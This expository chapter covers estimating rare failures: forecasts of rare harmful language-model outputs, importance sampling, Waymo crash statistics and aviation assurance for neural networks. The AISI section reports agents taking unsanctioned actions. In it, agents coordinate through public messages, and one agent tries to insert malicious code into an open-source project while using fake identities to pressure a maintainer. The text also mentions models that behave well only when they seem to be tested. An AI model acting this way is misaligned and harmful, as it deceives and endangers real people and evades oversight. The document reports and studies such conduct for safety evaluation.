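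A Gumbel variable exceeds x with probability 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/σ). Far out in the tail, ε is tiny and this probability is very close to ε. Its logarithm is −(x − μ)/σ, which is a straight line in x. For high x, the largest of N draws is about N times as likely as a single draw to exceed x, so the logarithm for a single draw follows the same line, lowered by ln N. If the largest scores behave like a Gumbel, then, the score ψ(n) that marks the top 1/n of queries satisfies

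ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types applies, or how large a sample must be for the line to be a good approximation. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type by analogy with training. A language model's error falls along a predictable curve as training continues, and they suggest that picking the best of n queries is a similar kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that one will fit. They acknowledge that forecasters could test how well each of the three types fits.

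### A forecast in numbers

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, which has a score of −2.22, and the tenth highest is one in a million, which has a score of −2.63. The eight between them lie exactly on the fitted line, which has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. On this line, −ln p falls by a third whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Since −ln p is 9.21 for the top 1 in 1,000 queries, it is 9.21/1.5² = 4.09 for the top 1 in 100,000. The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is then e^(−4.09), or 1.7%.

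A small bend in the tail changes this forecast greatly. The table compares the straight line with two curves from extreme value theory that pass through the same scores at the top 1% and top 0.1% of queries.

| Number of queries | Tail with a maximum (ξ = −0.2) | Straight line (ξ = 0) | Heavier tail (ξ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.79% |
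| 100,000 | 0.23% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.42% | 6.5% | 71% |

Ten scores are far too few to distinguish these curves. The line also depends heavily on the highest score. If the most dangerous query in the test had a probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to above 10%.

Extrapolation also improves the estimate of aggregate risk if the fitted line holds. The ten measured probabilities add up to 0.00017, an average of 0.17 in a million over the 1,000 test queries. On the fitted line, the average over all possible queries is about 1.3 in a million, about eight times the test average, because most of the risk comes from queries too rare to appear in the test. For a million queries, the aggregate risk is 15% based on the test average and 73% based on the line.

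### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom were at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the base versions of both. In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

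The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.67 powers of ten, a factor of about 47. Since 72% of the forecasts missed by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three on average. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.37 powers of ten, a factor of about 235.

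For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates. The straight-line method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. The difference between the methods was larger for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 powers of ten for the straight-line method and 3.7 for the normal distribution. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues forecast from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten.

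They also ran a smaller, more realistic test that counted any answer containing a key piece of harmful information. They sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of 1.5. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted when that risk would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned answers, such as ones in which the model gains power or avoids being shut down. Developers who build on a language model give it a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that sets its role. The researchers generated 100,000 of these for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how often it chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. On questions where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability of that answer above 50%, the method's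 average error was 0.19 powers of ten, compared with 0.28 for the normal distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in a longer task.

None of these forecasts covered more than three orders of magnitude, and the curves in the table above are already far apart at that range. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six. Jones and colleagues still expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because that means extending the line only a little on a logarithmic plot. In one of their applications, choosing which of two models should generate test queries, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

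### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a rare output directly, without fitting a tail across queries. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is much more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the new distribution, then

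probability of the output in use = average over q of [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x)

where I(x) is 1 if input x leads to the output and 0 otherwise. The weight p(x)/q(x) cancels the extra frequency of the inputs that q favours.

Suppose a model produces an output only when a query contains two particular words, each of which independently appears in one query in 1,000. The output has a probability of one in a million. The tester samples queries in which each word independently appears half the time, so a quarter of them produce the output. Each of those queries has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million, and a quarter of 4 in a million is one in a million, the correct probability. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is under 2% of the estimate. Plain random testing would need about 3.3 billion samples for the same precision.

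The tester in this example knew which words mattered, but testers usually have to find out. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two importance-sampling methods for doing this. One uses gradients to measure how much each token raises the model's score for the target output, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

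Both methods fail if they never find an input that produces the output, because the estimate is then zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried *activation extrapolation*. They ran the model on 65,536 random inputs and recorded its *activations* for each one, a list of numbers inside the network from which it calculates the scores of all possible next tokens. They split each list into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one with everything else. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may not be.

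The cryptographic function SHA-256 is an extreme example of why such a method could be useful. It scrambles any input into one of 2²⁵⁶ outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. But treating the function as random gives a good estimate, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most probable next token on random strings from one of eight distributions, such as English words or Python code. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, but allowed each method only about 65,536 runs of the model.

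The error score is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
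| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and the version that uses a random walk did better than the simpler version on the larger models. Wu and Hilton think interactions between tokens matter more in those models. Even so, the best score on the four-layer model, 1.48, is slightly worse than a method would get if its estimates were always ten times too high.

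The scores also benefited from information a tester wouldn't have. The formula is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this step. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation usually gave estimates that were too high. Their own method, multi-level splitting applied to activations, was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

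The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. That bias might suit a tester looking for catastrophic outputs, but not someone who has to investigate every alarm.

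The outputs in these experiments differ greatly from the ones that worry developers. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out one unwanted token, whereas real failures involve long answers or actions in the world. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) comes closer to these failures by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query. Jones and colleagues need this probability for their forecasts, and they suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure it.

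### When the forecast no longer applies

All these methods give a probability for a stated distribution of inputs. In the worked forecast, the average elicitation probability was about 1.3 in a million. Suppose that after release, one query in 1,000 comes from a new application in which the harmful output has a probability of 5%. Those queries would add 50 in a million to the average, making the output about 40 times as common. A test based on earlier usage would contain none of these queries. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries in their experiments and left changes in the kind of query to later work.

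The forecast can also be wrong when a rare kind of query scores far higher than the line predicts. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that causes the harmful output every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the ten highest scores and the forecast of 1.7% for 100,000 queries stay the same, even though there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries contains the phrase and has an elicitation probability of 100%. No check of how well the line fits the ten scores would reveal the error.

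Wu and Hilton worry about a deliberate version of such a jump, in which a model behaves well when its input looks like training or a test, and badly otherwise. They suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over a distribution broad enough to give some weight to every input the model might receive in use. That would require methods that work at extremely low probabilities and on far larger models than theirs.

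Fixed test sets also make safeguards look more reliable than they are against users who adapt their requests to the model's responses, just as self-play made KataGo look stronger than it was against an opponent trained to beat it.

Jones and colleagues object that targeted search, an alternative to their method, can find outputs too rare ever to occur in use and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. The first objection fails when someone is trying to cause the output, as it did for image classifiers. Jones and colleagues also propose that developers keep measuring the elicitation probabilities of real queries after release, watch the highest ones and update the forecast. This would reduce the problem of a changing query population, because the data would come from current use, and would give developers more of the tail to check the line against.

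### Ten runs out of 122

The methods so far estimate how often an output occurs, once someone has decided which outputs count, but they do not measure how bad each one is. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published data that show the difference between frequency and severity. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge by *agents*, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

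Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. But this figure combines seven models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% |

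The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs each model got. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been about 21%.

The intervals also assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. For these reasons, the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals suggest. AISI also warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

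Even a perfect estimate of the rate would not show how serious the worst action was. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. Scientific American reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

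If each of the 19 actions has a loss of 1, the average loss per run is 0.16. If the most serious action has a loss of 10,000 instead, the average is 82. In both cases, 8.2% of runs include an unsanctioned action, and the confidence interval for that share is the same. As with any sample, the worst action in these runs doesn't limit how bad a future one could be.

Whether harm occurred also depended on events outside the model. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. It adds that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being alert. If the maintainer had approved the code, the count would still have been 10 runs out of 122.

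## Driverless cars: what many millions of miles can show

Statistical testing suits road crashes better than a language model's harmful outputs. People mostly agree on what a crash is, governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades, and other road users rarely try to cause one. In driverless taxis, software does all the driving within an operational domain, such as certain parts of a city, with nobody in the driver's seat. The evidence on these taxis also comes from the streets where they work, so the sample comes from the operating distribution as long as the cars and streets stay the same.

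### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They wrote for RAND, a US research institute, and started from the figures for 2013. In that year, 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile is an independent trial, the distance n at which a fleet with that death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record is given by

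(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

This calculation applies the rule of three, counting each mile as a trial. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the fleet has to drive them without a death. A fleet that killed 20% fewer people than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of doing so. After one death, the distance needed for the same claim rises to about 435 million miles.

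The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes, not deaths. One crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent events. The blog cites 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths for one year. Counting crashes lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the required distance to about 300 million miles, which hardly changes the argument.

### Why an improvement takes billions of miles

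A clean record over 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To show that they are better, a tester has to distinguish two death rates, and chance variation makes this hard when the rates are close. Over n miles, a fleet with death rate λ has about λn deaths, with a standard deviation of √(λn). Human drivers with rate H would have about Hn. For 95% confidence that the fleet is better, the gap must be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

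(H − λ)n ≥ 1.645√(λn), so n ≥ λ(1.645/(H − λ))²

If the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one, the formula gives 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 43. But the test would succeed only half the time, because the fleet's count would be above its average about as often as below it. For an 80% chance of success, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which raises the distance to 11 billion miles. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles, mainly because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates.

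Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate, but the formula is unreliable for them. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this kind of calculation for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock recommend the formula only when they expect more than 30 failures, so their 20% example is sound. For a fleet with 90% fewer deaths, however, the formula gives about 70 million miles, which is too low because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

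The human death rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show through test-driving before release that their cars cause fewer deaths. A reduction in injuries takes fewer miles to detect because injuries are more common. US drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, and 161 million miles of test-driving would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

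### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has now driven further than that. According to its public safety data, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports the company's statement that it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it covers Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months. The taxis drove these miles in commercial service, so the miles came after the decision to release the cars.

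The comparison needs an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips. Waymo bases this estimate on police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark.

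Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, while federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. For crashes with any injury, Waymo assumes that 32% of human crashes are missing from police records and raises the human benchmark to account for them. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
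| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |

Waymo chose the methods, but these reductions are too large for most of the known problems to explain. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the last reduction is still 74%. Empty taxis lower the number of injuries because nobody inside can get hurt, but airbags can still deploy, and airbag crashes fell by just as much. Waymo's benchmark for the human rate of serious-injury crashes in San Francisco also changed, from 0.44 per million miles to 0.39 in the June edition three months later. That change is small compared with the gap between either figure and Waymo's own rate, which was 0.02 in the June edition.

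A harder objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that the taxis are safer than current traffic, but alert, sober drivers would be a stricter comparison. Nobody can calculate their crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which was still under peer review when Waymo described it. In that study, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent car models.

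### Which crashes became rarer

The next table divides the injury crashes by type. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, because it comes from billions of miles, and assume that Waymo's crashes are independent. They leave out any error in the correction for unreported crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
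| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Between vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

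The method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the paper's main results as 85% fewer serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The newer figures cover nearly five times the distance and are close to these.

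Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, checked the claim with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, which has not yet passed peer review, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 977 incidents with driverless and test vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police in each case. Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

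Their results also help explain the weak figure in Waymo's data for being hit from behind. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, with an interval of 63% to 98%. They have much less control over being hit from behind, which happened 40% less often, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often.

Fifty million miles were too few for a precise comparison with human drivers on less common crashes. The study contains three crashes with cyclists, which puts Waymo's rate 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% below to 269% above. This result doesn't show that the cars were more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers were. Waymo's later record clearly suggests they were safer, with nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

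### What the record says about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The three crashes in its most serious category may include fatal ones. At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, for both its own cars and human drivers.

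Teoh and colleagues provide a rough benchmark. In the areas and years they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the figure that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. How Waymo compares depends on how many of its three most serious crashes were fatal:

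| Fatal crashes among the three | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Waymo's rate would be significantly below the benchmark of 2.2 with one fatal crash, but not with two. Because a single crash could reverse the conclusion, and the benchmark doesn't match the streets Waymo drives on, Waymo is right not to claim a result yet.

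The large fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but this inference assumes that the ratio of injuries to deaths is similar for Waymo and human drivers. Human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death. A much larger share of Waymo's crashes are rear-end collisions, so its ratio may differ. A fault that caused a few very severe crashes would hardly affect the injury rate but could raise the death rate.

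### New software and new cities

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software since the service began. The company says splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison. But passengers ride with the current version, and a total dominated by older ones can hide a change for the worse.

Suppose an update made the cars as likely as human drivers to have a serious-injury crash, about 20 times their previous rate. In the first week, over 4 million miles, we would expect 0.8 such crashes. If one happened, Waymo's total would rise from three to four. Human drivers would have had about 59 over the same total distance, so the published reduction would still be 93%.

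Evidence from the new version alone builds up slowly. By the rule of three, it would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate is no higher than human drivers' rate, which would take three and a half weeks. For deaths, it would need Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for 16 months to reach that distance.

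Problems show up sooner in more common types of crash. Over 4 million miles, there would be about 15 injury crashes at the human rate and fewer than three at Waymo's usual rate. A general decline in driving quality would therefore show within a week or two, but a fault that appears only in an unusual situation would not. For this reason, Waymo relies on separate tests and safety reviews to approve each version, then uses the road data to check whether they worked.

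In a new city, the same software faces a different distribution of driving conditions. Among the five areas, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so even cities with plenty of data don't provide a single figure that Waymo could apply to the next one. None of the five has much snow, and Waymo has driven too little on freeways to compare crash rates there. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company now operates in 15 US cities, ten more than its comparison covers.

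Atlanta shows how long it takes to gather enough evidence about safety in a new city. Waymo (2025) left it out of the comparison because the cars had driven too few miles there, and Waymo (2026) included it for the first time. By June 2026, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, which appears in the data as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious-injury crashes per million miles, well above the human rate of 0.22. The evidence on crashes with any injury is much stronger, because the cars had about seven and human drivers would have had 56.

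Small samples can also make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than human drivers', but this figure came from two crashes in little more than half a million miles. Over the 21 million miles Waymo had driven in Austin by June 2026, its rate of injury crashes was 84% lower than human drivers'.

### One fault in every car

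In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across two lanes. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software of 444 cars in February 2024, explaining that the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because of its unusual angle to the tow truck.

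The two collisions were a common-cause failure, since both cars ran the same software in nearly the same situation. Because such failures are possible, a clean record is weaker evidence than the mileage suggests. Two fleets could each average 0.04 crashes a day but have very different crash patterns. In the first, crashes are independent and happen about once every 25 days. In the second, a rare condition, such as a citywide power cut, occurs on one day in 1,000 and causes 40 crashes at once. The chance of 100 days without a crash is only 2% for the first fleet but 90% for the second. Adding cars to the second fleet would increase its mileage but wouldn't make the condition occur any sooner, so the number of trials for this kind of fault is the number of days, however many cars are on the road.

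Waymo's intervals assume that crashes are independent. This is reasonable for most of the 182 injury crashes, which happened over several years in five areas, often because another driver made a mistake. It is much less reasonable when the intervals are used to rule out a rare event that would affect hundreds of cars.

Some shared faults never enter the crash statistics. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars because the cars could drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, when children may be crossing the road. Austin's school district had counted 19 such violations by then and continued to report new ones after Waymo updated the software. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so the count alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars were worse.

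Waymo's crash record in Austin did not reveal the problem. By June 2026, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, whereas human drivers would have had about 3.6. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, notes more generally that overall failure rates can miss "risk hot-spots", such as negligent driving behaviour or a shift of risk from one group to another. Driverless cars could crash less often than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous to children near a school bus.

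One clear advantage of identical software is that a successful repair reaches every car. Waymo installed its fix for the towed-pickup fault across the fleet within about a month of the collisions. No regulator can correct a mistake in every human driver that way. The school-bus violations show that a developer still has to check whether the repair worked.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

Almost all miles are uneventful, so road testing is an inefficient way to study crashes. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing it with simulation and other methods. A developer can run the driving software in a simulated street and use importance sampling, which means making dangerous situations much more common than they really are and then reweighting the results to correct for the change.

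Suppose a developer wants to know how often a driverless car crashes when another driver moves into its lane just ahead. In real traffic, 99% of these drivers leave a wide gap, 0.99% a tight one and 0.01% a very tight one. The developer runs 10,000 simulations and uses a very tight gap in half of them. To correct for this, the developer weights each run by its gap type's share in real traffic divided by that type's share in the simulations.

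| Gap | Share in traffic | Simulated runs | Weight | Simulated crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 99% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tight | 0.99% | 4,000 | 0.02475 | 4 | 0.099 |
| Very tight | 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 500 | 0.1 |

The weighted crashes add up to 0.199. Dividing by the 10,000 runs gives an estimate of about 2 crashes per 100,000 lane changes. If the developer had sampled gaps at their real frequencies, 10,000 runs would have contained 0.2 crashes on average, and most tests of that size would have contained none.

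The gain in precision makes the estimate more sensitive to crashes in situations that seem safe. A single crash among the wide-gap runs would carry a weight of 9.9 and raise the estimate from 2 to about 101 per 100,000. By the rule of three, 1,000 wide-gap runs without a crash can't rule out a crash rate of 0.3%, or about 300 crashes per 100,000 lane changes. The developer would need some 150,000 wide-gap runs without a crash to lower this bound to the size of the estimate. Simulating that many is feasible, but developers will only do it if they suspect that the easy cases might matter.

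Errors in the traffic model cause errors in the estimated rate. If very tight gaps make up 0.05% of real lane changes instead of the 0.01% in the model, the true rate is about 6 per 100,000, three times the estimate. The estimate will also be too low if the simulated drivers brake more considerately than real ones, or if the simulated sensors work better in rain than real ones. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct these errors.

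A situation missing from the model contributes nothing to the estimate. Before December 2023, a developer could have simulated millions of encounters with tow trucks and still missed the fault if every towed vehicle followed straight behind its truck. Reconstructing real crashes makes the scenes more realistic but doesn't solve this problem. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are good results in situations where people crashed, but they can't reveal situations that a person would handle easily and the software would not, since those don't appear in records of human crashes.

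Simulation and road data are most useful together. A developer can simulate the same scenes with every new version of the software, whereas road testing is too slow to measure how often each version has severe crashes. Road data can show whether the simulator correctly predicts the number of common crashes, such as minor rear-end collisions. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its estimate of deaths. Correct predictions are encouraging, but they don't directly test the simulator's accuracy in rare situations.

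### Which claims the mileage supports

The evidence is very strong that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on surface streets in the areas Waymo has compared. Two research groups reached this conclusion by different methods, and the effect is much larger than the plausible errors in the benchmark. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems a fair description.

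The claim doesn't extend to driverless cars in general. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo doesn't yet operate. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors, which publish little or no mileage data. A lower crash rate also doesn't show whether the current software is safe enough. Waymo itself bases that judgement on its safety reviews, and outsiders can't check that judgement from the crash totals.

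The miles driven so far are beginning to provide evidence about deaths, and another few hundred million with few fatal crashes could establish a large reduction. That reduction would be an average over the software versions used and the streets driven. No feasible number of miles could rule out the possibility that the cars share a fault that appears only in a situation the fleet has not yet encountered.

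## A network that finds the runway: building a reliable system from an unreliable part

Waymo collected most of its crash data after its cars had started carrying passengers. An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that a plane is safe before it carries passengers, and aviation regulators require far lower failure rates than road data have shown for cars.

Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, has developed a landing system that would have to meet such limits. It uses neural networks to find a runway and guide a small aircraft towards it, with a camera as its only outside sensor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean used this system as their example in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), which EASA described as a first major step towards a method for assuring software that learns from data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks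 (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) applies the same ideas to a network that spots other aircraft. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes flight tests of the landing system, carried out with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

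Regulators require that any failure likely to destroy a large passenger aircraft be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. The limit is looser for smaller aircraft, and FAA guidance allows one in a million flight hours for the lightest single-engined class. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares a required error rate of one in a billion with the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

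The comparison is rough. The 97% is the accuracy of a 2019 network when an answer counts as right if the correct label is among its five best guesses. Its first guess was right about 84% of the time. Accuracy is also measured per image, while the aviation limit is per hour. Daedalean's camera takes six images a second, or 21,600 an hour. If any single misread image could cause a crash, the network could misread only about one image in 20 trillion to stay within the limit. In practice the system combines many images, so an error rarely matters unless it persists, as when the system keeps following the wrong strip of asphalt.

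By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one per billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 would need 342 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

Two papers from 1993 showed that this limit applies to all software. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, examined the usual ways around it. Developers can record how quickly failures become rarer as they fix faults and extend the trend, but this also takes far too much testing to support a claim of one in a billion. Or they can have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. The combined system's low failure rate then depends on the versions failing independently, which nobody can confirm without the testing they were trying to avoid.

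Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a clean record can give. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of a billion more. An assessor can start with a more favourable opinion of the software, but then almost all of the final confidence comes from that opinion rather than from the test.

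DO-178C, the main standard for critical software on airliners, requires developers to trace requirements down to the code and the code back to requirements, and to do more checking where a failure would be worse. It doesn't require a measured failure probability. This tracing doesn't work for a neural network because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, nobody can inspect or understand its millions of parameters one by one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also considers the existing standards insufficient, because they assume that requirements drive development, whereas data drive the development of a neural network.

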